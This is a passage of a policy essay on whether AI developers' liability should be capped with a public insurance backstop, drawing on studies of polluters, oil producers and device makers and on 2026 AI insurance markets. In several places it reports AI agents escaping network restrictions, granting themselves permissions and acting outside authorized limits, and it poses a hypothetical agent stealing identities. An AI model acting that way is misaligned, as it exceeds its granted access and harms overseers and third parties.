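American law lets the Environmental Protection Agency charge polluters for cleaning up toxic sites, which costs about $43 million per site on average. If the polluter is an insolvent subsidiary, the agency may try to collect from the parent company. Courts in some regions used to allow this whenever the parent could control the subsidiary. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting plant.

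The ruling gave parent companies new protection in those regions and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions in a sample of 6,953 parents, allowing for differences between parents and between chemicals. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5% to 9% relative to the others.

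These plants cut back by 15% to 17% on changes to production that reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment, while their output and employment didn't change detectably. In the terms of the accident model, they took less care at the same level of activity. The effect was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory predicts, because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary can't pay.

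The increase of 5% to 9% is modest, but it happened even though other environmental rules still applied and solvent subsidiaries still had to pay for their own cleanups. The closest counterpart in AI is Google DeepMind, whose parent, Alphabet, is one of the richest companies in the world. This study suggests that if a law shielded Alphabet from DeepMind's debts, DeepMind might become less careful even though its own liability hadn't changed.

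### Compulsory bonds for Texas oil producers

Texas did the opposite in 2001. A new law made small companies responsible for more of the damage they caused, by requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond. Most small producers bought one from an insurer, which promised to pay the state for environmental costs if the producer went bankrupt. A producer with a poor safety record or weak finances could expect to pay more for its bond.

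Producers had to get a bond when they next renewed their annual licenses. The renewal dates depended on when each company had first applied, so they were unrelated to how careful it was. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, could therefore compare producers that already had a bond with similar ones that were not yet due to renew.

About 6% of producers left the industry immediately, in addition to the roughly 9% that would normally have left in a year. The exit rate rose by about 12 percentage points among the smallest two-fifths of producers but didn't rise among the largest fifth. Producers that left had 42% more rule violations per well than those that stayed. The smallest 80% of the remaining producers cut their oil output by about 4% on average, while the largest fifth didn't cut theirs.

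Environmental outcomes also improved. The share of departing producers that abandoned unplugged wells, which can pollute groundwater, fell by about half. Well blowouts and violations of water rules also fell. Departures probably explain little of the drop in violations. If 6% of producers leave and their violation rate is 42% higher than that of the others, the average rate falls by only about 2.5%, assuming both groups had the same number of wells per producer.

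These environmental results are less certain than those on departures. Blowouts and violations are rare, so Boomhower had to compare several years before the law with several years after it, and something else might have changed in the meantime. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) makes that less likely, at least for water violations. They fell noticeably among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones, although both groups faced the same oil prices and inspectors.

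*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) is the best evidence that judgment-proof firms take too little care and that compulsory insurance can help. In the published version, Boomhower also found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. For a $100 billion AI disaster, a developer with $20 billion resembles the small drillers, while one with $400 billion resembles the large ones, which had little reason to change.

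Companies can also escape liability by selling the assets that might create it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue American oil and gas wells were especially likely to be transferred to low-revenue firms, and that transferred wells were less likely to be plugged. An AI developer could similarly license its riskiest system to a company with few assets, so a law that relied on liability would have to make it follow the system and not just the current owner.

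### When liability stopped useful products

Liability can also discourage work that society wants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after its implants failed, and many patients sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. Implants were a tiny part of the business of DuPont and other large suppliers, so many suppliers stopped selling to implant makers rather than risk a lawsuit.

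Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, the two products at the center of liability lawsuits at the time. Patents for the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated the cost of the devices that were never developed at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the value of any injuries avoided.

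The study measured innovation, not how much care firms took. Congress helped implant makers by protecting their suppliers and left the makers themselves liable, so the study supports exempting suppliers more than it supports capping what manufacturers owe. In AI, the suppliers would be cloud providers and chipmakers, which Trout's exclusive liability would protect.

In another study, Galasso and Luo found that less liability went with less innovation. *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016) reports that states that limited doctors' malpractice liability had 14% fewer medical device patents. A plausible reason is that doctors who worry about lawsuits are more willing to pay for safer equipment.

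*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), Galasso and Luo's most relevant study for a backstop, followed 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020. Major lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. While one was active, the defendant was about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new product in the same category. Its other products were unaffected, its patenting didn't slow, and new products returned soon after the lawsuit ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones, judging partly by how often reported problems involved death or injury. Companies may have designed safer devices or held back riskier ones, and either would count as taking care.

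### Routine harm and rare disasters

| Study | Change in liability | Response | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akey and Appel | Parent companies gained protection | 5% to 9% more ground pollution | Routine pollution |
| Boomhower | Oil producers had to insure cleanup costs | Fewer abandoned wells, violations and blowouts | Mostly routine, with some accidents |
| Galasso and Luo, implants | Suppliers faced more lawsuits | 36% fewer implant patents | Not measured |
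| Galasso and Luo, device makers | Makers faced active lawsuits | Fewer new products, but safer ones | Injuries to patients |

None of these studies examined disasters that might happen once in several decades. Blowouts come closest, but they were common enough for Boomhower to count them every quarter. He also describes a 2002 study by Alberini and Austin, which found fewer toxic accidents in states with strict liability than in states with negligence rules, except among the smallest firms. However, these states may differ in many ways besides their liability rules.

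Managers probably respond less to a rare disaster than to routine harm. A plant manager who pollutes the ground every week can be fairly sure that someone will eventually have to clean it up. If a disaster has a 1% chance each year, an executive who ignores the risk for ten years has about a 90% chance of leaving before it happens. Akey and Appel found that pollution rose mainly at companies whose executives earned more when the share price was volatile, which suggests that managers' pay can weaken or strengthen the effect of liability.

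Waiting for AI disasters won't show whether liability makes developers more careful. Suppose five developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing one, and a new liability law cuts that to 0.5%. The chance of a decade without a disaster rises from about 61% to 78%, so such a decade would be likely whether or not the law worked. Researchers have to look at developers' decisions instead.

### Lawsuits, filings and lobbying

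AI developers have changed their products after lawsuits. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. The company announced new protections for minors, and a year later it said it would bar minors from open-ended chats with its characters. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month.

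Liability is a plausible reason for these changes, but newspapers, parents and regulators were asking about the same harms. A lawsuit also brings bad publicity, so its timing can't show whether a company feared paying damages or losing customers. And the victims were users, so these cases are weak evidence of how developers treat people who don't use their products, for whom Weil thinks liability matters most.

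Developers know about the risks to strangers. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic discloses that models have gotten around network restrictions and given themselves permissions they hadn't received, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Anthropic also concedes in the filing that developers can't fully control what a model does. But a company selling shares has to disclose its risks, and shareholders can sue it for hiding them. The disclosure therefore shows that liability to shareholders affects what Anthropic writes, but not whether liability to victims affects how it trains its models.

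Lobbying is similarly hard to interpret. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill suggests it expects liability to be expensive, but a company would want to avoid that expense whether or not it planned to take less care afterward. Amodei's request for a waiver covering certain safety conversations concerns a different problem, which is that legal risk may discourage developers from cooperating on safety. Neither position shows how much either company would spend on safety if its liability doubled.

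### The pauses of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after their agents reached outside systems without permission. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October because it didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

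These pauses show that developers will sometimes accept at least a short delay in a race. Fear of liability could explain the pauses, since a company whose agents break into someone else's computers can expect lawsuits. The liability rules hadn't changed that summer, but each incident gave developers a reason to raise their estimate of the damages they might owe.

Suppose a pause costs a developer $1 billion in delayed sales. Under full liability, the damages avoided would alone justify the pause if it cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. If liability were capped at $20 billion, the pause would have to cut the chance by five points. After an alarming incident, a developer might believe that pausing would cut the chance by one point but not by five, so a cap could make a large difference to whether it pauses.

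Other explanations fit the pauses just as well. Regulators and members of Congress were watching the companies closely. Customers are unlikely to want an agent that ignores its instructions, so the shelved model may simply have been a bad product. Employees and executives who believe their own warnings about AI would also want to stop after such an incident, regardless of the company's liability. Only competition can clearly be ruled out, because it gave each company a reason to keep going.

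Competition does explain Anthropic's earlier decision, in February 2026, to drop its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Nothing about liability had changed to explain the decision. The company may have believed that pausing alone would only give the lead to a less careful competitor, in which case conviction and competition were both reasons to continue.

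Anthropic still paused some of its training that summer. The pledge had covered a decision that might have put it behind its competitors, while the summer's pauses lasted weeks and its largest rival was pausing too. This suggests developers will spend some money and time on safety but are much less willing to fall behind. A liability cap would affect decisions about such modest spending and delays more than decisions that could put a developer behind its rivals.

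### Racing, shared research and overconfidence

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reaches a similar view of the industry. He now thinks other forces distort developers' decisions at least as much as limited assets do. He writes that this conclusion surprised him, because his earlier work had treated judgment-proof developers as the main problem.

Trout thinks private insurers could cover about $20 billion at most. By his 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a liability of that size, while several startups probably couldn't. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

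This argument rests on intuition rather than evidence, and the $20 billion figure makes limited assets look less important than they would be in a larger disaster. But if Trout is right, his argument weakens both sides of the dispute over a backstop. An executive who wouldn't take more care with another $80 billion at stake probably wouldn't take less care if a cap removed $80 billion of liability. Moral hazard would be small, but so would the benefit of making judgment-proof developers liable for more, unless insurers also controlled what the developers did.

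He thinks racing does the most damage to precautions against rare disasters. A chatbot that makes things up loses customers, so competition pushes developers to fix it. But a safeguard against a catastrophe that may never happen attracts few customers and takes time away from the next model. As evidence of neglect, he cites reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted more emphasis on safety research. The survey is weak support, because people can want more safety research without knowing how much each company does.

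Safety research also has spillovers, meaning that rivals can use the results without paying for them. Suppose a $300 million project would save each of five developers $100 million in expected damages. Together they would save $500 million, but none would pay for the project alone. Doubling their liability wouldn't change that, because each would still save only $200 million.

A cap that cut each developer's saving to $20 million wouldn't change the decision either, as long as the five acted separately. But suppose they formed a mutual to pay for research together. The research would save its members $500 million without the cap, so the mutual would fund it, but only $100 million with the cap, so the mutual would refuse. A cap could therefore do more harm than it appears to today if developers began funding research jointly.

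Overconfidence also makes liability less of a deterrent. If a developer underestimates the risk of a $100 billion disaster tenfold, it would have to be liable for $1 trillion to offset the error, which is more than most developers could pay. Even well-meaning developers can make this mistake. If five developers independently judge whether a dangerous model is safe, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe, there is a 23% chance that at least one will release it. Trout calls this the unilateralist's curse, after a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues.

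The American nuclear industry shows how concern for reputation can make firms take more care where liability has had little effect. Since 1975, reactor owners have shared the cost of one another's accidents, but they formed no effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The accident turned the public against the whole industry, and owners realized that one careless company could ruin the rest. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and puts pressure on their managers. In one case, it gave damaging information to the federal regulator and got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed.

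Four years is a short time in which to test shared liability, and the federal regulator's power to revoke licenses supported the institute's work. Frontier developers also share a reputation, but a careless developer might gain billions of dollars from being first, while the public's anger would fall on its rivals too.

### A test that could work

If a state changed its liability rules, researchers could see whether developers changed their behavior. One candidate for such a test was Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent then secretly steals people's identities. Under current law, the victims might have to name a precaution the developer should have taken. The bill would make the developer liable if a human who did the same thing would be, provided that neither the user nor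 any company that had modified the system intended the harm or could have foreseen it.

Akey and Appel could compare plants in different regions, but a regional comparison would not work for frontier developers, which usually sell the same model everywhere. Rhode Island's law would expose every major developer at once, leaving no unaffected group to compare them with. Rhode Island also has only about 0.3% of the country's population, so its law would barely change what a developer expected to pay.

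A law in California would matter more. Researchers could then compare products within each company, since such a law would affect agents that send emails and spend money more than chatbots that only answer questions. If liability makes developers more careful, they should add more safeguards to the agents than to the chatbots after the law passes. Researchers would have to choose their measures beforehand, such as days of testing before a model's release, an agent's default permissions, and the share of computing power used for safety work.

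The small number of developers limits what such a study could detect. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and testing time typically varies by half its average from one release to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% change, the top of Akey and Appel's range, researchers would need about 480 releases before the law and 480 after it, or 24 years of releases in each period. With two years of releases before and two years after, they could reliably detect only changes of about 30% or more.

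Far more companies use AI agents than develop frontier models, and a study of these users could copy Boomhower's design. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. Where insurers adopt the exclusions, a business loses its generative AI coverage when its policy renews, and renewal dates fall throughout the year. Researchers could compare businesses that have just lost this coverage with similar ones whose policies renew a few months later. If the businesses without coverage give their agents fewer permissions or have people check more of the agents' work, liability affects care. This wouldn't test frontier developers, and it would work only if enough insurers used the exclusions, and few have so far.

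Reported incidents would be a poor measure of safety in any of these studies, because a company that fears lawsuits may report less without becoming safer. Between 1999 and 2019, the Food and Drug Administration collected some reports of medical device problems in a database that it did not disclose to the public. Galasso and Luo used it to show that lawsuits were more likely when information about problems was public. To avoid the problem of underreporting, AI developers could likewise report every incident confidentially to a regulator, which would publish only some categories. Researchers with access to the full records could then check whether developers prevented more incidents in the published categories, which victims' lawyers could see.

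## Whether the lack of insurance slows frontier development now

The lack of insurance seems to have done little to slow frontier AI developers so far. As insurers retreated from AI in 2026, Anthropic completed the largest share offering in history. Yet both sides of the dispute over a backstop tend to assume that this lack holds developers back. Supporters say the industry needs a backstop to keep growing, and critics fear one would lead developers to start risky projects that they now avoid. The lack of insurance may matter more to businesses that use the developers' models, though most of the evidence for that comes from people who sell insurance.

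### What developers can buy

Developers can buy coverage for only a very small fraction of the losses that the disasters in this debate could cause. Besides Munich Re's $50 million policies, CSIS lists specialist insurers that offer each customer $25 million to $50 million. It also cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks. That would cover at most 0.3% of the losses from a $100 billion disaster.

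George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said in October 2026 that the biggest AI companies were willing and able to buy billions of dollars of coverage, but that coverage on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth." The article quoting him, carried by Hindustan Times, doesn't give the price they would pay. At the rates AI Frontiers assumed for catastrophe bonds, $5 billion of coverage would cost $500 million to $700 million a year, and some developers might prefer to bear the risk themselves.

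Insurers can handle one large loss more easily than thousands of linked ones. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from a single company. He worries more about one developer's mistake causing 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. If a faulty model led to 10,000 claims of $1 million each, insurers would owe $10 billion.

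The insurance economist Martin Eling makes a similar distinction in a study summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He thinks insurers can manage operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, but would have much more trouble with failures that hit many organizations together. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways such losses could accumulate across different kinds of insurance. RAND also found that misinformation dominates reported AI incidents and that lawsuits mostly concern intellectual property. This data doesn't help insurers price the risk of a pathogen designed with a model's help.

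OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers that a company owns and funds itself. A captive can buy reinsurance from other companies, but otherwise it only sets aside money the developer already had.

### Silent coverage and the new exclusions

Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk today falls under policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call silent coverage. Suppose a hospital's AI agent cancels urgent appointments by mistake and patients sue. If the hospital's liability policy covers negligence and doesn't mention AI, the insurer may have to pay for a risk it never priced. According to the law firm Fenwick, cyber policies could similarly cover a data breach involving an AI system, and technology liability policies could cover software errors.

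Customers who rely on silent coverage may also find that they aren't covered. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims over social media addiction. CSIS cites the case as a warning about what may happen when an AI claim under an old policy reaches court.

Insurers have started to end the ambiguity by excluding AI. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Carrier Management (2026). The last category includes defamation. Rosanes explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a contractor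 who used AI for a single estimate could lose coverage under this form for a later claim on that job.

Rosanes traces the widely quoted figure of 2,369 exclusions to Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance. The company found 4,078 state-level filing records through July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. The records cover several kinds of business insurance, although Bloomberg Law describes all 2,369 as general liability exclusions.

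The figure is a poor measure of how many businesses have lost coverage. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed, so many of the records must be from the same insurers filing in different states. An insurer with an approved exclusion also doesn't have to use it. AIG told a regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, and Bloomberg Law calls the rollout limited so far.

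### Developers and their investors

Anthropic has already agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, and its insurance didn't cover the full amount (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The company's filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are unlimited promises to cover someone else's losses. These may mostly concern ordinary business disputes, but a company that was holding back for lack of insurance would probably avoid making them.

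Anthropic doesn't seem to be waiting for insurance before it expands. Its revenue rose 1,300% in the first half of 2026, to $16.3 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). It had an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion, compared with a loss of $1.8 billion a year earlier.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*. The request for checks suggests the company was worried about safety, but fear of liability may also have played a part, as it may have in the pauses that summer.

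Liability and missing insurance are different restraints, however. The developer with $400 billion and a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would pay $1 billion a year to insure the whole loss at a fair price, if such insurance were available. Without insurance, it loses the same amount on average. Its project has to earn the same amount either way, so missing insurance slows it down only if its owners would pay more than $1 billion a year to avoid the risk of a huge loss, or if someone refuses to deal with an uninsured company. Unlike fair insurance, a free backstop would remove part of the $1 billion cost.

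Investor demand for Anthropic's IPO was strong despite the company's warning about insurance. Its registration statement, quoted in National Law Review, said it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, "leaving us exposed to potentially significant uninsured losses." The company and its founders sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million. The shares sold for $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available. Some new investors got fewer than they had asked for. Including a private placement, the sales totaled more than $107 billion.

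Investors and analysts told reporters they worried about a bubble, the cost of financing AI, and whether Anthropic could keep competitors away. They didn't mention uninsured disasters in these accounts.

Investors may still have taken the warning into account. If they valued an expected loss of $1 billion a year at ten times that amount, they would take $10 billion off the company's value. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offering price, so the discount would be less than 1%. A discount that small wouldn't be noticeable in a final price 12% above the middle of the expected range, but it also wouldn't stop a developer from raising money.

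Some investors seem to care about insurance. According to Hindustan Times, insurers sell specialty policies to major AI companies partly to reassure nervous regulators and investors. Even a small policy shows that an outsider has looked at the risk and accepted some of it.

Executives may care more about their own coverage. Directors and officers insurance protects them when someone sues them personally, and Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for it. David Sacks has suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny this coverage because of a safety problem the company had reported internally. That might make executives much more cautious, but a backstop for disaster victims wouldn't replace their lost coverage.

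Anthropic's share sale is also poor evidence about smaller developers. CSIS points out that business customers often refuse to work with suppliers without proof of insurance, so a startup selling an AI agent to hospitals might lose sales without a policy. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named customer of the insurer AIUC in February 2026. But such policies cover ordinary claims, far below the level at which a backstop would start.

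### The businesses that use the models

CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. Its most striking example is oil shipping, where nearly all major ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. In 2012, the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude, and most of the world's tankers stopped transporting Iranian oil. This worked because the ports required insurance, whereas a business generally doesn't have to prove it's insured before it starts using an AI agent.

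CSIS predicts that AI adoption will slow if insurers apply their exclusions when policies next renew, but it concedes that the exclusions aren't much of a problem yet because existing policies generally cover AI. It also cites the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who expect worries about insurability to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted" and point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims.

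Surveys offer only indirect support for the forecast. Trout and colleagues cite one, without saying who paid for it, in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. A hospital that expects an AI agent to make mistakes has good reason to wait even if it is fully insured, so the survey doesn't show that insurance would have changed their decisions.

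The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries. More than 90% said their companies needed coverage for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. This demand doesn't show that companies are holding back without coverage, since people also want insurance for things they would do anyway, such as driving.

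Interest in AI insurance was highest among companies that already used AI heavily and in the United States and China, which lead in adoption. The heavy users clearly didn't wait for the insurance they say they need. If missing insurance were the main obstacle to adoption, one would also expect strong demand from companies that had held back. This isn't conclusive, because heavy users have more to insure.

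Rajiv Dattani of AIUC said that legal liability had held back wider use of AI at larger companies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). PYMNTS adds that some in the industry consider AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. AIUC also estimates that a poor insurance market could cost the United States $200 billion in output over a decade, about a tenth of the roughly $2 trillion predicted gain from AI. It got that number by lowering the country's AI readiness score in an International Monetary Fund forecast of AI's benefits. The estimate isn't evidence that insurance affects readiness by that much, because AIUC assumed the size of the effect.

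Construction contractors provide a rough test of whether insurance exclusions slow AI adoption. Insurers had filed no standard generative AI exclusions in mid-2025. A year later there were thousands of filing records, mostly for coverage that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. Rosanes reports an industry survey in which the share of contractors seeing a measurable business impact from AI rose from 17% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. There is no sign that contractors retreated from AI, though the survey measured benefits rather than use, and adoption might have grown faster without the exclusions.

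Many businesses may not know about the exclusions. Lucas (2026) writes in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that most brokers' clients haven't checked their coverage. Exclusions can't deter companies that don't know about them, but businesses could learn about them quickly after insurers refuse a few large claims.

The contracts that AI customers sign are better evidence of how much risk they will accept. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If a company pays $2 million a year and a faulty agent costs it $50 million, it can recover at most $2 million. OpenAI does protect customers against some intellectual property claims. CSIS reports that large companies routinely accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because otherwise they would have to do without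 frontier AI. Some hospitals and banks have probably delayed projects over liability, but nobody seems to have measured how many of those projects would have gone ahead with better insurance.

### Why utilities refused to build

In the 1950s, reactor suppliers and electric utilities said they would not build nuclear plants without protection from liability. Trout and colleagues use the utilities' refusal as evidence that insurance makes new technology possible. The companies wanted Congress to protect them, so they may have been partly bargaining. Still, they would have lost little by refusing, because a utility could burn coal and sell the same electricity, and reactors were only a small part of a large supplier's business. DuPont was in a similar position when it stopped supplying implant makers.

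A company such as Anthropic has no comparable alternative, because frontier models are its main business. Suppose a utility is worth $500 million without a reactor and $520 million with one. Its owners come out ahead on average by building it only if the chance that an accident bankrupts the company is below about 4%. Now suppose an AI developer is worth $100 billion if it stops building new models and $1.5 trillion if it continues. Its owners come out ahead on average by continuing as long as the chance of bankruptcy is below about 93%.

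Limited liability protects shareholders in both AI companies and utilities. It helps explain why AI investors can tolerate the lack of insurance, but not why utilities balked at it. The size of the potential profit better explains the difference.

Lenders can also restrain uninsured companies by requiring coverage, as they did with builders and airlines after September 11 to protect the buildings and planes that secured their loans. No American law makes frontier developers carry catastrophe insurance, and there are no reports of lenders demanding it. A developer that raises $107 billion from shareholders could do without any lender that demanded such insurance.

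### What a backstop would release

If missing insurance isn't slowing frontier developers, a backstop probably won't produce a surge of new investment. In the critics' example, the $20 billion cap saved the developer $600 million a year and added about $6 billion to its value, or 0.4% for a company worth $1.5 trillion. A cap could still persuade a developer to pursue a project that barely breaks even, and it would still make the $300 million precaution cost the developer more than it saves. The critics' warning about carelessness is therefore stronger than their warning about faster growth.

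Supporters also lose an argument, because Congress can't reasonably justify a backstop as something frontier AI needs to grow when investors are competing to fund it without one. They can still argue that victims would otherwise go unpaid, or that insurers would withdraw suddenly after a disaster, since neither argument depends on developers being short of insurance today.

The lack of insurance is more likely to restrain businesses that use AI, especially since Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents. But a backstop for developers' liabilities would be the wrong remedy. A clinic facing a $2 million claim would get nothing from a federal backstop that starts at $25 billion. Even 10,000 claims of $1 million each would total only $10 billion.

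Federal reinsurance for the clinic's insurer might work better. If the government covered part of the cost when one model caused thousands of claims, insurers would have less reason to exclude AI from ordinary policies. More businesses might then use AI agents, and developers would earn more and build more. This would not limit developers' liability, but the government would have to start paying at a much lower level of losses.

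### If the law required insurance

The lack of insurance does not restrain frontier development now, but it would if the law required coverage. If Congress required every frontier developer to carry $80 billion of coverage tomorrow, none could comply, and the industry could operate only if a government backstop filled the gap. Supporters of a backstop would then be right that the industry needed one, but only because of the insurance requirement.

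A smaller insurance requirement shows how the effects might balance. Suppose the law caps liability at $20 billion, the developer with $400 billion must insure that full amount, and the government covers any losses above it for free. Suppose also that private insurers eventually offer this coverage at five to seven times the expected loss, the price AI Frontiers assumed investors would charge. The $300 million precaution still halves a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster.

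| Developer's yearly cost | With the precaution | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability, no insurance | $800 million | $1,000 million |
| $20 billion cap, no insurance required | $400 million | $200 million |
| $20 billion cap, insurance required | $800 million to $1,000 million | $1,000 million to $1,400 million |

In the last row, the high price of private insurance roughly cancels the subsidy from the cap. The developer pays at least as much as it would under full liability, so it has no new reason to expand. It also buys the precaution, which lowers its premium by $500 million to $700 million a year. A startup with a few hundred million dollars in revenue couldn't afford the premium or the precaution, so a uniform requirement would favor the largest companies.

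If coverage became cheaper, the subsidy would return. A premium equal to the expected loss would be $200 million a year, and the precaution would again cost more than it saved. The result in the table also depends on the insurer noticing the precaution and lowering the premium in response.

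## Whether a public backstop would weaken private insurers' monitoring

In the last example, compulsory insurance made the developer buy its $300 million precaution only because the insurer noticed the precaution and lowered the premium. Monitoring costs insurers money, and critics of a backstop worry that they will stop doing it once the government pays for the largest losses. Supporters expect a backstop to draw insurers into a market they have mostly avoided, where they would start inspecting developers.

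### What an insurer gains by looking

An insurer can charge safer clients less, or make every client pay the first part of any loss (a deductible). It can also send engineers to inspect clients, and refuse to cover those that won't adopt the safeguards it requires. Some car insurers offer discounts to drivers who let them record how they drive. Trout cites a study in which safer drivers were more likely to accept this monitoring, and those who accepted it then became 30% safer.

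Monitoring saves an insurer only the claims it would otherwise have paid. Suppose monitoring cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by half a percentage point. An insurer with a $500 million policy limit would save an average of $2.5 million a year, while one with a $20 billion limit would save $100 million.

Now suppose the insurer's engineers cost $20 million a year, the changes they demand cost the developer $30 million, and the government pays everything above the policy limit without asking for it back. The insurer and the developer then gain from monitoring only if

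policy limit > yearly cost of monitoring and changes / cut in the yearly chance of disaster

Here that is $50 million divided by 0.5%, or $10 billion.

| Policy limit | Claims avoided per year | Worth $50 million a year? |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $2.5 million | No |
| $2 billion | $10 million | No |
| $10 billion | $50 million | Breaks even |
| $20 billion | $100 million | Yes |

The number of insurers also matters. If 40 insurers each took $500 million of a $20 billion policy, each would save $2.5 million and would rather let the others send engineers, so they would have to hire inspectors together.

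Even a single insurer with a $20 billion limit might not insist on the $300 million precaution, which would save it only $100 million in claims. If insurers charged no more than the expected loss, a competitor could cover the developer without the precaution and leave both itself and the developer better off. Monitoring can therefore make a developer only about as careful as losses within the private layer justify, so it can't replace the incentive that a cap removes.

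Savings from preventing smaller accidents can help pay for monitoring. If the same engineers also cut the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 20% to 10%, even the insurer with the smallest limit would save another $50 million, enough to cover the program. The public would then get the lower risk of disaster without paying for it. But this works only if the same changes prevent both kinds of accident. An insurer that pays only the first $500 million has good reason to prefer a filter that stops frequent small accidents to a containment system that stops rare large ones.

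### Crowding out and crowding in

Economists say public coverage crowds out private coverage when it replaces insurance people would otherwise have bought. Suppose a private market would eventually sell each developer $20 billion of coverage. If the government covered losses above $500 million for free, developers would stop buying the other $19.5 billion. The value of monitoring to the insurer would fall from $100 million a year to $2.5 million, and the insurer would probably stop inspecting developers.

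The opposite prediction, crowding in, is that insurers avoid AI because they fear the most extreme losses, and will sell more coverage once the government takes those on. A weakness of this argument is that policy limits already protect insurers from extreme losses on policies sold to developers. An insurer that sells a developer $500 million of coverage loses at most $500 million, whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

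The argument is stronger for the insurers of hospitals and other businesses that use AI, since the limit on each policy doesn't protect them from thousands of claims at once. Crowding in therefore seems more likely if the government reinsures these insurers than if it indemnifies developers.

Trout and colleagues believe that the nuclear and terrorism programs gave private insurers the confidence to take on more risk. But in his earlier paper, Trout writes that the government had to "strong-arm insurers into offering coverage" in both cases. It is therefore hard to tell how many insurers came back because they felt safer rather than because they had no choice.

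### Fuel tanks in Michigan

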